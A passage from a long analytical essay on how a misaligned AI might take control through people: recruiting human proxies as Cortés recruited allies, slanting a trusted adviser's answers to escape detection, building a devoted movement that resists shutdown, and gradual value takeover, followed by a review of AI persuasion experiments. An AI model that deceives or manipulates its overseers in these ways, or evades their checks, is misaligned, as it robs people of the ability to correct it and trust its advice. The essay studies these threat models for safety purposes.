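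Kokotajlo thinks weapons explain only part of Cortés's success. If Cortés had given his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them and gone home, they probably would not have conquered Mexico. Kokotajlo guesses that the invaders were also better at strategy and diplomacy because they had experience of conquest and their opponents did not. If so, an AI would need an edge over its opponents about as large as the one Cortés had, not the ability to persuade anyone of anything. Kokotajlo suggests imagining a war between two groups of humans, one of which has AI advisers who somehow end up as the real rulers.

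The Spanish conquest of Mexico is the closest match for the proxy plan. The people of the city of Tlaxcala joined Cortés without having to share his aims, because they had their own reasons for wanting the Aztecs defeated. Kokotajlo notes that the Spanish later broke their treaties and took control of their allies as well. *Cortés, AI Risk, and the Dynamics of Competing Conquerors* gives a more favorable account, in which the allies received substantial long-term benefits. An AI might likewise keep its promises to people who helped it if it wanted a reputation for doing so.

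Critics told Kokotajlo that he had underrated disease. He added a caveat limiting his conclusion to times of chaos, then withdrew the caveat after reading three history books. Smallpox struck the Aztecs after Cortés had captured their emperor and found allies. But the Incas were already suffering from a plague and a civil war when Pizarro arrived. Afonso had no such help, but he had the advantage of attacking ports with better ships. Disease can't explain all of the conquests, but none of them clearly shows cunning alone defeating greater numbers.

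Luck is harder to rule out. Kokotajlo finds it too much of a coincidence that three such conquerors came from one small region in the same period, and says the conquistadors had few failures to set against their successes. But some expeditions did fail. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez, who had earlier been sent to arrest Cortés and lost to him, led about 300 men into the interior of Florida, and four of them survived.

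Rivals can also adapt to a would-be conqueror, though the Incas did so too late. Manco Inca, whom the Spanish had installed as a puppet ruler, escaped and destroyed four columns of their reinforcements, but he could not retake his capital. Japan had more warning. Dutch traders told its government about Commodore Perry's expedition before his American warships arrived in 1853, and Japan modernised quickly and kept its independence. People today are more like the Japanese than the Aztecs in this respect, since they have been reading about AI takeovers for decades. They can also switch an AI system off, and the peoples Cortés conquered had no comparable power over him.

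An AI might act before it was ready. According to *Cortés, AI Risk, and the Dynamics of Competing Conquerors*, Cortés attacked early because he feared another Spaniard would conquer the Aztecs first, and he could easily have lost. A group of AIs worried about rival AIs would face the same choice, and human allies might give it enough confidence to strike sooner. People would then have a good chance of defeating the first attempt. However, the essay adds that an AI unsure of winning has more reason to use terror than one that can win easily.

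### The trusted adviser

An AI that already advises people in power doesn't need to help an unknown proxy gain power. A leader first finds it useful, then uses it out of habit, and eventually lets it summarise documents, draft replies and decide what deserves the leader's attention. It answers nearly every question honestly and slants its answers to the few that matter to its goals.

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes a politician whose AI accuses a longtime adviser of disloyalty. The politician hears support for the accusation from several sources. The chief of staff mentions that the adviser has not been around much, a think tank publishes charts showing that the adviser's foreign policy suggestions have been poor, and constituents write in to demand action on an issue the adviser said to ignore. Some of this is true and some is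 invented, but all of it can be traced back to the AI. When the politician asks for the other side, the AI provides the weakest counterarguments available. The politician also remembers ignoring one of the AI's warnings about an infrastructure bill, after which the state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs.

In this story, the AI has to be right about most things and filter what the leader learns from other sources, but it doesn't have to be eloquent. It may not have to lie either, since choosing which true facts to mention can be enough. Cody Rushing, who wrote the post, thinks leaders will have strong incentives to trust such an AI, because anyone who checks everything will fall behind those who don't.

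Governments are giving AI the opportunity. In January 2026, the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, promised to put leading AI models on every classified and unclassified network in his department. Officials do not always check what AI tells them. A commenter on Rushing's post mentions an English police force that banned visiting football fans partly because of a previous visit that an AI had made up. The police chief resigned. Nobody had set out to deceive the police, so the case is evidence only of how easily officials can accept a false claim.

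The difficult part for the AI is slanting important answers without getting caught. Suppose it slants five of the 1,000 answers it gives a leader in a year. Staff who check a random 2% of the answers have about a 10% chance of checking at least one of those five. If all five concern important matters and staff check half of the answers on such matters, the chance rises to about 97%. Leaders also tend to get second opinions on the decisions an AI would gain most by influencing, and people who stand to lose from a decision usually complain.

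However, staff may read a slanted answer without noticing the slant, and asking the same AI to check its own work gives them no independent check. Rushing doubts that the truth will come out by itself. The AI that sorts the leader's messages may block a person harmed by the lie, and if that person does get through, the leader may treat what they say as one argument against many. A competing AI could expose the lie, but it might collude instead or never see the relevant evidence. Even if the two AIs argued in front of the leader, the leader might simply side with the one they prefer.

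### Persuasion or deference?

One commenter doubted that Rushing had described persuasion. Human technical advisers are often biased too, and may for example exaggerate the threats their own field studies. Politicians sometimes trust them too much or too little, but democracies have survived. The commenter expects AI advisers to cause similar problems unless events become so hard to follow that leaders have to defer to the AIs on nearly everything.

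Rushing answered that human advisers have had limited influence because each reaches only a few decision-makers, who still do most of their own thinking. An AI could advise the leader, the leader's staff and the leader's opponents at once, while also summarising what each of them reads. Rushing agreed that the AI might not have to be very persuasive. The commenter replied that the problem should then be called a temptation to defer to competent AI, and that "extremely persuasive" was an odd phrase for the title of a post that hardly depended on persuasive skill.

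A deliberately slanted answer from an AI that advises officials is still manipulation, but it works because the AI's earlier good answers led them to trust it. Experiments that measure how far an AI can shift a stranger's opinion in one conversation could therefore miss this danger completely. A better way to detect it would be to track how often officials overrule their AI, and whether they do so more often when it is wrong.

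The exchange also showed that Rushing had in mind an AI that outperforms humans at every task they can do remotely and makes AI research go 100 times as fast, which puts it at or near superintelligence. The commenter usually thinks about somewhat weaker systems and was much less worried about those. Leaders could still defer to a weaker system in an area where it is unusually good, such as budgeting or computer security, but they would have less reason to consult it about whom to fire.

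### Changing what people want

Both of the previous plans depend on a small number of people, any of whom could be voted out or arrested. In *The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model*, a fictional AI called Toddler Shoggoth tries to win over a large part of the public instead. It understands people very well and can plan far ahead, but it runs in one large data center and can't move elsewhere without becoming much less capable. If it tried to build a drone factory, someone would shut it down. Winning over a few of its caretakers wouldn't make it safe, because legislators or foreign governments could still act. So it decides to turn the public against shutting it down before it pursues physical power.

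The AI builds a movement with a message that different audiences can read in different ways, an idea the post takes from the political philosopher Leo Strauss. Devoted followers see the AI as something close to a god. More skeptical supporters read the message as a metaphor for a prosperous partnership between people and AI. The most cynical understand that the AI is going to win and think they had better join it. Those who see through the simpler readings have reasons not to expose them. As the movement grows, switching off the AI begins to look like an attack on the movement's members, and the company that earns money from their devotion is reluctant to do it. Supporters then press for looser restrictions, which let the AI reach more people.

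Building a religious movement would take much more persuasive talent than being a trusted adviser. Linch uses Muhammad as the human benchmark, and few people in history have come close to that level. The AI would have the advantage of answering every follower personally, at any hour.

The post treats its analysis as very uncertain and gives each condition a subjective score out of 10 for how favorable it is to the plan. AI's ability to plan and its ability to influence people both get 3, and the difficulty of shutting AI down in its current form gets 8. The score for planning looks low after the summer of 2026, when agents at OpenAI worked together in secret. The most serious problem for the plan is that the world is not close to having a single dominant AI, a condition that gets 2. With many capable AIs, at least one would probably try something faster than founding a movement. The plan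 also needs AI to remain at an intermediate level for years, and a fast takeoff would rule that out.

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts describes a less dramatic version in *Partial value takeover without world takeover*, a post on world spirit sock stack. People's tastes and customs change all the time, so an AI with unusual values could promote them openly without trying to seize power. In her example, an AI likes red vertical stripes near the letter X. It could put them on a flag, attach a meaning that people find appealing and hope the flag catches on. An AI that talks to billions of people could also speak as though everyone already held its values, or as though important people did.

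Grace argues that gaining influence could be a better bet for an AI than waiting for a chance to take over. Control of 1% of the world might be worth roughly 1% of the future. Suppose an AI could either try to win everything by force, with a one in 1,000 chance of success, or reliably get its way on 1% of the future through influence. If it values the future in proportion to its share, influence is worth ten times as much. In the terms of *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, the prospect of influence makes the peaceful option more valuable, so the AI would need better odds before it attempted a takeover.

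The calculation does not work for every goal. An AI that wants never to be switched off gains little from being 1% safe. If an AI advocates openly for its goals, developers also learn what to train out of the next model. An AI's odd values would last longest if they seemed harmless or appealed to customers, so a preference for red stripes would be more likely to last than a campaign against human government.

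If Grace is right, people should expect less secret scheming from weaker systems and more visible attempts to change human values, well before any AI could take over the world. She thinks the result could be very bad, because humanity might lose most of what it cares about without anyone seizing power. It could also be fairly harmless. If people enjoy talking to each other and an AI gradually changes their symbols to suit its own tastes, the people and the AI may both be satisfied. Much of this would also not count as manipulation, because a blog post in favor of red stripes, for example, doesn't bypass anyone's judgement.

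### The AI-box experiments

Many of these plans would fail quickly if the people in charge of the AI refused its requests. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, informally tested whether people would keep refusing in the AI-box experiments of the 2000s. He played an AI confined to a computer, and a volunteer played the guard who could let it out. They exchanged typed messages for at least two hours, and the guard could win by refusing every request. By Yudkowsky's account, the guards let him out in three of five games. He won the first two, then one of three played later for more money.

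Because a human played the AI, the games are evidence about what a talented person can do, which makes them more relevant to weaker systems than to superintelligence. But they are poor evidence, because there were only five and a volunteer loses little by giving in. Yudkowsky has also kept the transcripts private, so nobody else can judge whether his methods would have worked on a guard who thought the danger was real. The games do count against the claim that no sensible person would ever open the box.

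### What happens after it wins?

A commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* asks what the AI would do after one of these plans succeeded if it still couldn't run civilisation without people. The outcome might resemble a chief executive choosing a set of values and convincing everyone to live by them. People would still mine quartz, repair power lines and make chips, and if they stopped, the AI would eventually stop running.

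Ajeya Cotra, in her newsletter *Planned Obsolescence*, defines a self-sufficient AI population as one that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. It would need robots, power plants and chip factories as well as intelligence. An AI that killed everyone before reaching this point would also destroy itself. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, therefore treats progress towards self-sufficiency as a rough measure of how much bargaining power humans are losing.

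For now, AI depends heavily on human labor. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation with the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee, Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain the current AI population. Lee gives examples of work that is hard to automate completely, such as climbing telephone poles and crawling through narrow spaces to connect cables. If every employee in the semiconductor industry disappeared, he thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, even with all the machines and textbooks. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on these workers' unwritten knowledge because it is profitable, and that a sufficiently general AI could work out the rest by trial and error. She thinks it is more likely than not that AI will be self-sufficient within ten years. Lee gives this less than a 10% chance within twenty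 years, and his median estimate is fifty.

An AI could depend on people without being at their mercy, though. Stalin could not have run the Soviet Union's mines himself, but his need for miners did not give them control of the country. Workers have power over a ruler when enough of them can refuse at the same time, and an AI that carried their messages and advised their leaders would be in a good position to prevent that. Cotra accepts that AI systems might take over and stay firmly in control while still needing people for important physical work. Lee can imagine a society in which an AI makes all the high-level decisions and people wear cameras and get exact instructions through earpieces. He thinks this could be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything, but hopes that people wouldn't put up with it.

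The number of people an AI needs also affects how it could control them. If it needed tens of millions, a general strike would be very hard for it to survive. Cotra points out that if it needed only a few hundred or a few thousand, a small group of willing or coerced helpers could be enough.

Another commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* answers the dependence objection by arguing that the AI would get people to build what it lacks. It would convince everyone that alignment was solved, encourage them to deploy robots that could run civilisation, and then take over. The commenter adds that people would probably also deploy the robots if alignment really had been solved. The early stages of success and catastrophe could therefore look much the same from the outside.

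This plan may not need much manipulation, because companies already want robots and automated factories. The AI only has to keep people from changing their minds. It could also hide some of the work, as the misaligned system does in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). Cotra describes the last steps in the interview summarised as *Ajeya Cotra on whether it's crazy that every AI company's safety plan*…. AI systems that beat the best human experts at any remote computer task could use human labor to build themselves robot bodies. Within one or two years, they might be running chip factories, doing repairs and gathering raw materials without people.

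If the catastrophe is human extinction, or any other outcome in which people are no longer useful, gaining control through people is mostly a first stage. A weaker system uses people to gain time, permission and factories, and a much stronger one then causes the catastrophe. The stronger system may be a different one, which gives the weaker system its own alignment problem. Unless it can pass on its goals, its work will serve another system's goals instead. It might even use its human supporters to delay the development of more powerful AI, which from the outside would look a lot like support for AI safety.

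An AI could also stop at the first stage and rule through people indefinitely, or change their values until they did what it wanted without orders. Whether this would count as a takeover depends on whether people could reverse it. Human dictatorships often weaken when the dictator dies and the successors fight each other. An AI would not die of old age, but it would run on machines that people had to keep repairing.

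## Could manipulation cause catastrophe without any AI seeking power?

An AI that builds a movement or slants its advice to a leader is pursuing a goal. But AI persuasion could also do lasting damage when the AI has no goals of its own, or even when it has good ones. The damage might be a catastrophe in itself or leave society less able to prevent a different one, depending largely on whether people could still undo it.

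### Cheaper propaganda

In *Persuasion Tools*, Kokotajlo (2020) describes software that helps people change other people's minds. Some already existed, such as the data analysis political campaigns use to target messages and the feeds that choose what news people see. He also expected persuasive chatbots and "coaches" that follow a conversation and suggest what the user should say next. A coach could draw on data from millions of conversations with similar people, which no human persuader has.

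These tools can do harm without having goals of their own, because people use them to pursue theirs. Kokotajlo compares ideologies to species competing in an ecosystem. Better tools help a movement keep its members and win new ones, and large movements have the most money and data for building such tools. He therefore expected fewer and stronger ideologies, with fewer breakaway groups. One reader replied that the number of ideologies might stay the same while each became harder to leave, which would also damage public debate. Kokotajlo conceded that he had perhaps been wrong to emphasise the number.

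In a later comment, Kokotajlo also imagined AI letting one censor do the work of hundreds and doubling the effect of slanted media. In his illustration, with older tools, each weekly hour of content favoring an ideology moves a person two percentile points towards it. Someone who watches five hours a week would move 10 points with those tools and 20 with AI. The numbers are invented, and he called for research on how the real ones have changed over time.

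Kokotajlo expected only a moderate decline in how well society reasons, because defences would improve along with persuasion tools. Even a small decline worried him, since it would come just when people needed to notice and solve the problems of advanced AI. It could also make wars and revolutions more likely. In his view, the date that matters for AI takeover is the day it becomes too late to prevent one, and that day comes sooner if society reasons badly. Persuasion tools are therefore a risk factor, meaning that they make a catastrophe more likely but are not themselves the catastrophe.

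The post's subtitle, "AI takeover without AGI or agency?", suggested a stronger claim than this. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly everything people can.) When a reader asked about this framing, Kokotajlo called that part of the title a mistake, though he thought one odd case might fit the description. In that case, people use a persuasion tool on themselves as a joke, to make themselves care about paperclips. It works so well that they keep using it and set out to conquer the world for the sake of paperclips. He considers this very unrealistic, but he does expect people to use such tools to strengthen the beliefs they already have. In both cases humans would do all the planning, so "takeover" seems the wrong word, however bad the result.

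Another reader doubted that a movement that valued paperclips could win even by accident, because movements with more appealing values would outcompete it. Kokotajlo saw little reason to expect the most appealing values to be good ones.

There is some historical evidence about whether this kind of damage lasts. People have blamed the printing press for Europe's religious wars and radio for the rise of totalitarian movements. A third reader thought both media had become more truthful as more voices gained access to them, and hoped the same would happen again. Kokotajlo replied that debate seems to move towards the truth in science and sports betting, but not in religion or politics. Europe's religious wars ended only after more than a century, and a similar conflict today could involve nuclear weapons.

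### How a weakened society could collapse

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) describes an accumulative hypothesis, in which a series of smaller disruptions gradually weakens society until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. She contrasts this with the decisive hypothesis, in which an existential catastrophe comes from an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligence seizing control.

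Her example takes place in 2040. Deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible, automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and surveillance is everywhere. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash and riots break out. Because years of disinformation have left people distrustful, they struggle to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

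In this story, manipulation helps prevent people from recovering from a blackout that it didn't cause. Manipulation is again a risk factor, and people could reduce the danger at any time before the attack, for example by making power grids sturdier or rebuilding trusted sources of news.

The final step, from collapse to permanent collapse, is the hardest to believe. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that humanity survived and recovered from the fall of earlier civilisations. She answers that the modern world is much more interconnected, and cites COVID-19 as a local crisis that quickly became global. But connections also helped the world recover from the pandemic. Companies were shipping vaccines across the world about a year after it began, and global economic output was above its 2019 level by 2021.

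The two hypotheses are compatible. A misaligned superintelligence would find it easier to take over a society that had spent ten years losing its ability to agree on facts.

### Training AI to please people

Persuasive AI might appear even if nobody wanted to spread an ideology. Beth Barnes's *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021) explains why. AI learns most easily when it can attempt a task many times and quickly find out how it did. A persuasive conversation may last only minutes, and the developer can then ask the other person what they think. By contrast, an AI learning to run a company might wait years to find out whether a plan had worked. Barnes calculates that $100 million would pay for 30 million ten-minute conversations at $20 an hour.

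People's immediate answers are an imperfect measure of persuasion, because people may say they agree and then change their minds or never act on what they said. Developers can partly solve this by surveying them again several days later. Even with that delay, persuasion would still be much easier to train than planning over months or years.

Developers can also produce a persuasive AI by accident, since rewarding answers users like encourages sycophancy. An assistant asked about a political controversy may get its highest ratings for arguing the user's side well and presenting a weak version of the other. The assistant has no stake in it, but it leaves each user more certain of what they already believed.

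Barnes doubted that AI could achieve much in short conversations with people who had no reason to trust it. Evolution should have made humans fairly resistant to manipulation by strangers, and political canvassing seems to have small effects. Friends and partners probably have much more influence, and Barnes thought an AI companion might sway its user's opinions about as much as a charismatic, opinionated spouse.

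AI could change which ideologies survive. Many movements try to pass on their beliefs unchanged, but children rebel, teachers disagree and people learn facts that contradict what they were taught. AI could remove many of these obstacles. Parents could choose an AI tutor that taught their own views all day, and a government could choose one for the whole country. People would also have a new reason to avoid outsiders, who might expose them to an AI trying to convert them. Barnes thinks that in the extreme case, society could split into isolated groups that cooperate poorly, or end up under stable authoritarian rule.

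Isolated groups would mainly be a risk factor, because they would find it hard to agree with one another on how to handle dangerous technology. They would also be hard to bring back together, because their members would have learned to fear the outside arguments that might change their minds.

A worldwide authoritarian regime could be a catastrophe in itself. Dictatorships have often weakened when a new generation grew up not believing in them, or when people could see that foreigners lived better. A worldwide regime would have no foreign rivals for people to compare it with, and it might get each new generation to believe in it by teaching every child through AI.

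Barnes guessed that persuasion was perhaps a tenth as large a threat as ordinary alignment failure, and also gave reasons to doubt the whole scenario. Past alarms about declining public reasoning seem mostly to have been wrong, and people have long been able to fake photographs without causing much harm. The scenario also depends on a takeoff slow enough that people have years to adopt AI companions and children can grow up with AI tutors.

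### Culture and government without people

An authoritarian regime of this kind would still need people to believe in it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) ask what would happen if culture and government stopped needing people at all. They argue that these systems serve human interests partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting, and partly because the systems cannot function without human work and thought.

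Ideas have always needed living people to hold them and pass them on. A religion that told all its members to starve would disappear along with them. If AI systems come to write most stories and news, choose who sees them and make up much of the audience, this limit no longer applies, and ideas could spread because they suit machines.

Kulveit and colleagues give a mostly harmless early example. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes turned into a moody and occasionally hostile character called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it online, and these became part of the training data for later models. Even Llama 3.1 405B, a model from another company, would start behaving like Sydney after a few lines of prompting.

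Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the police and army. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, so even a dictator has to keep many of them content. States funded mainly by oil tend to depend less on their citizens and respond less to them. Kulveit and colleagues expect something similar if states come to rely on taxes on AI profits and use AI to keep order. Elections might continue, but politicians would increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean.

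Much of this would involve no manipulation. People may choose AI companions because they are patient and always available, and governments may choose AI officials because they are cheap. But manipulation could weaken resistance to the process. A company that profits from replacing people has good reason to spend some of the profits on changing public opinion. Governments could try to protect citizens by regulating AI's influence on culture, but that would give them more control over what citizens believe just as governments came to need them less.

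Kulveit and colleagues regard permanent human disempowerment as an existential catastrophe in itself. In a mild version, people might live comfortably and create more art than ever but have little say over the future. In a severe version, they might lose basic freedoms or even the means to survive. Either would be hard to reverse, because strikes give people little leverage when nobody needs their work.

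In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues all describe a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He argues that their accounts include feedback that makes things worse, but none that would slow the slide. He points out that people respond to what they think is coming. If enough customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Similarly, people who expect AI to take their jobs might organise against it long before it could.

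This is a fair criticism of emphasis, but Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people wouldn't notice the problem and stop it. They answer that companies and countries that hold back may lose to those that don't. Much therefore depends on whether people resist while AI still needs their labor. Jedlička's view isn't entirely reassuring either, because he thinks conflict over the approach of advanced AI could be one of the most serious disruptions.

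### A helpful AI that is wrong

Even if developers build AI systems that sincerely try to help, those systems could persuade people of something false. Barnes suspected that the bigger risks from persuasion might arise in a world that had solved alignment in this narrow sense but wasn't good enough at philosophy to handle very persuasive AI.

Philosophy is an especially difficult case because nobody has a reliable way to check the answers. A developer training an AI in mathematics can use a computer program to reject invalid proofs. To improve the AI's ethical reasoning, the developer might ask professional philosophers to grade its arguments, but training would then reward whatever philosophers find convincing. Penalising the AI whenever it convinced them of a known falsehood might help, but only on questions whose answers are already known.

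For example, people may want to know whether computer programs can suffer. If they can, and a trusted AI mistakenly convinces everyone that they can't, society might run billions of suffering programs without concern. If the AI makes the opposite mistake, people might give up a great deal for machines that feel nothing.

In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith points out that people get philosophical questions wrong all the time without disaster. For instance, they disagree about whether a fetus is a person, so many are presumably mistaken. An error is existential only if it sets humanity on the wrong path more or less permanently. Early decisions about settling space or governing a world with very advanced AI might do this if later generations could not revisit them.

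Carlsmith also finds it plausible that systematic manipulation of humans by AI would be an existential catastrophe in itself. Even a well-meaning AI might have trouble avoiding it. The AI may know that people will say yes to one wording of a question and no to another, and it has to choose a wording. Asking people which wording they prefer may not help, because the wording of that question could decide the answer too.

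Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* gives reasons for optimism. Philosophy needs no laboratory, so AI might make progress quickly, and AI can presumably imitate whatever lets humans know things about philosophy. Carlsmith agrees that sufficiently advanced AI will probably be capable of good philosophy, but he is more concerned about whether it will actually reason in ways people would endorse on reflection. Even an AI that was better at philosophy than any human could be more persuasive than its accuracy justified.

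People could protect themselves by postponing irreversible decisions and consulting several AI systems, although systems trained on the same kind of approval might make the same mistakes. A false conclusion that everyone believed could last even if people were free to change course, because they would see no reason to.

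## How persuasive are AI systems now?

AI systems are now better than expert humans at changing people's minds in short text conversations, but there is little evidence that they have changed many minds outside experiments. Estimates of how easily a weaker system could gain control through people depend on which of these facts is given more weight.

AI's lead over humans is recent. Linch cites a 2025 meta-analysis of seven studies that found no significant difference between AI and human persuaders. AI does better in newer studies, which use stronger models. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven leading models in survey experiments with a combined sample of 19,145 and found the models more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

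### Against champion debaters

In the toughest test so far, Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with expert humans. Across four experiments, 6,923 people took part in 18,978 conversations. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or AI partner who tried to persuade them, and rated it again. The discussions lasted a median of 14 minutes, and the researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was human. A control group chatted with an AI about something other than politics.

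The human persuaders included ordinary people, winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament, debaters from the world championships, and canvassers from a UK fundraising firm. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. The experts could research the issues beforehand and competed for £1,000 bonuses.

In the first two experiments, AI shifted opinion by an average of 13.9 points more than the control conversation did. It beat the debaters by about 6 points, and in the third experiment it beat the canvassers by about the same amount. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% for the different groups of human persuaders in the first two experiments.

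In the second experiment, the researchers tried to close this gap. They gave debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said at key moments. They also made one version of the AI write messages about as short as the debaters' and wait about as long before replying.

| Persuader | Words per message | Delay before replying | Persuasive effect compared with unrestricted AI |
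|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | Under 1 second | n/a |
| AI held to human speed and length | 55 | 92 seconds | 4.2 points lower |
| Debaters | 54 | 95 seconds | 6.0 points lower |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 seconds | 4.1 points lower |

The coached debaters tied with the restricted AI, so AI's advantage seems to come mostly from how much it can write. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12. Across all the groups of persuaders, human and AI, those who made more claims changed more minds. The reason is less clear. Each claim might persuade people a little, a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that works on a particular person, or people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

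An advantage in typing speed would matter much less in a cabinet meeting, where everyone talks at about the same pace. But people mostly interact with AI through text, where it keeps this advantage. The experiment may also have held the humans back a little, because they could not paste in prepared answers or type while waiting for a reply.

Most of the effect had worn off when the researchers asked participants about the same issues again in September 2026, 5 to 10 months after their conversations. Among the 2,782 who replied, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Lasting influence would presumably require an AI to keep talking to people, but these experiments do not show whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

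### What makes a chatbot persuasive

In an earlier project, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues investigated why some chatbots persuade better than others. They tested 19 models on 707 political issues and collected 76,977 sets of responses. Simon puts the number of participants at more than 42,000, so many presumably took part more than once. The table gives the average gain in persuasiveness, on a scale of 0 to 100, from several changes.

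| Change | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power for training | 1.6 |
| Newer post-training of GPT-4o by OpenAI, with no change in size | 3.5 |
| A second model picks the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies (open models only) | 2.3 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, compared with a plain instruction to persuade | 2.3 |
| Information about the user | 0.4 |

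Post-training, in which developers shape the behavior of a model that has already learned to predict text, affected persuasiveness more than model size did. Picking the best of several drafts raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to 9. That made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A system could therefore be very persuasive but mediocre at most other things, and building one would not require a leading AI company's permission.

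The small gain from personal information is more reassuring, since many stories about AI manipulation depend on messages tailored to each person. But the models in this study knew only a few things about each user, such as age, politics and a short explanation of their view, while an assistant that had read someone's email for five years would know far more.

The researchers also checked 466,769 factual claims, using an AI system they validated against professional fact-checkers. The system rated 81% of the claims as accurate, but the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimate that an AI combining the most persuasive choices would move opinion by 15.9 points, and that about 30% of its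 claims would be false or mostly false.

Lying did not seem to make the models more persuasive. One model explicitly told to make up information was no more persuasive than the same model without that instruction. The errors look more like a by-product of making so many claims so quickly. In the later experiments against human experts, participants were also bad at noticing errors. Whether they thought a partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate.

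### From opinions to actions

An AI's effect on people's behavior is more relevant to takeover than its effect on their opinions, because a human proxy who agrees with the AI but does nothing doesn't help it. Researchers have only recently begun to measure effects on behavior.

In their fourth experiment with human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues gave each participant a £1 bonus and the chance to donate any part of it to Save the Children. They tested the AI against 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised money for that charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, talking to a canvasser raised the average donation by about 7 pence, and talking to the AI raised it by about 21 pence.

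This study is the source of the claim that AI is more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers. The ratio is correct, but the sums in the study are tiny. By contrast, AppcoUK's real campaigns for the charity raised £824,297 from 22,583 donors, or about £36.50 each. Linch thinks the study substantially overstates its result for this reason. When participants got another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI's nor the canvassers' earlier persuasion still had a detectable effect.

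Signing a petition requires a little more of people because they have to give a real name and email address. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which 14,779 UK adults talked with an AI for about seven minutes. In the treatment group, the AI tried to get people to sign one of eight real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. This increased the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second. Several researchers at AISI, which has run dozens of studies of AI influence with more than 80,000 participants, worked on the experiments.

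In both studies, an approach's effect on opinions was not correlated with its effect on signatures. In the second, giving people information about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight ways to get signatures, although it still increased them. The AI got most of its extra signatures from people who already supported the cause, while it changed opinions mostly among those who did not.

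An AI that needs people to act on its behalf may find it more useful to mobilise sympathisers than to change minds. It could look for people whose goals already suit it and encourage them to act on those goals, as Cortés did in Tlaxcala.

In the petition study, persuasion may also have had less effect on actions that took more effort. Participants could click up to 100 times to raise extra money for the organisation behind the petition. The persuasive conversation increased clicks by an average of 2.3, but this result was not statistically significant when the researchers left out one petition about child poverty. One dull task is limited evidence, though smuggling computer chips would demand far more of people than clicking a screen.

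### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

In all of these experiments, the AI had someone's attention and a topic to discuss. An AI trying to change public opinion without arousing suspicion would have to wait for the topic to come up. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested how well that would work.

Researchers built a chatbot service with web search and a voice mode, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After giving people four weeks to get used to the service, they randomly assigned 3,160 of them to groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other participants used an ordinary chatbot.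 At the end, some of them also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

The researchers treated support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a vote in a referendum. One open conversation moved the vote by 21 percentage points. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved it by 1 point, which was too small to distinguish from zero. On a more sensitive measure that combined three questions, the covert effect was just detectable at 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the open conversation's 0.36.

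Part of the explanation is that many people in the covert group never heard the message. The researchers had chosen basic income because it comes up easily in conversations about jobs and money, and they had expected nearly everyone in the group to see it mentioned. After five weeks, only a third had. They then added economic news and suggested questions to everyone's home page, but 40% of the covert group still never saw a mention of basic income. Other political subjects would have been even harder to bring up. Abortion, for example, came up in 0.04% of conversations.

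But the message had little effect even on people who received it. The estimated effect on them was 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of that of the open conversation. Users whose habits gave the chatbot more opportunities to persuade them had more than twice as many persuasive conversations, but they did not change their minds more. The covert chatbot typically devoted 54 words of a conversation to basic income, compared with 212 in the open one. A passing remark in a discussion of household budgets is probably easy to ignore.

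The comparison is a little unfair to covert persuasion because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while a covert remark might have been weeks old by the final survey. In the 2025 study of 19 models, around 40% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. If the effect of the open conversation about basic income faded at the same rate, its advantage would shrink from about tenfold to about fourfold. This correction is rough because the 40% figure comes from a different experiment, but the covert method would still look weak.

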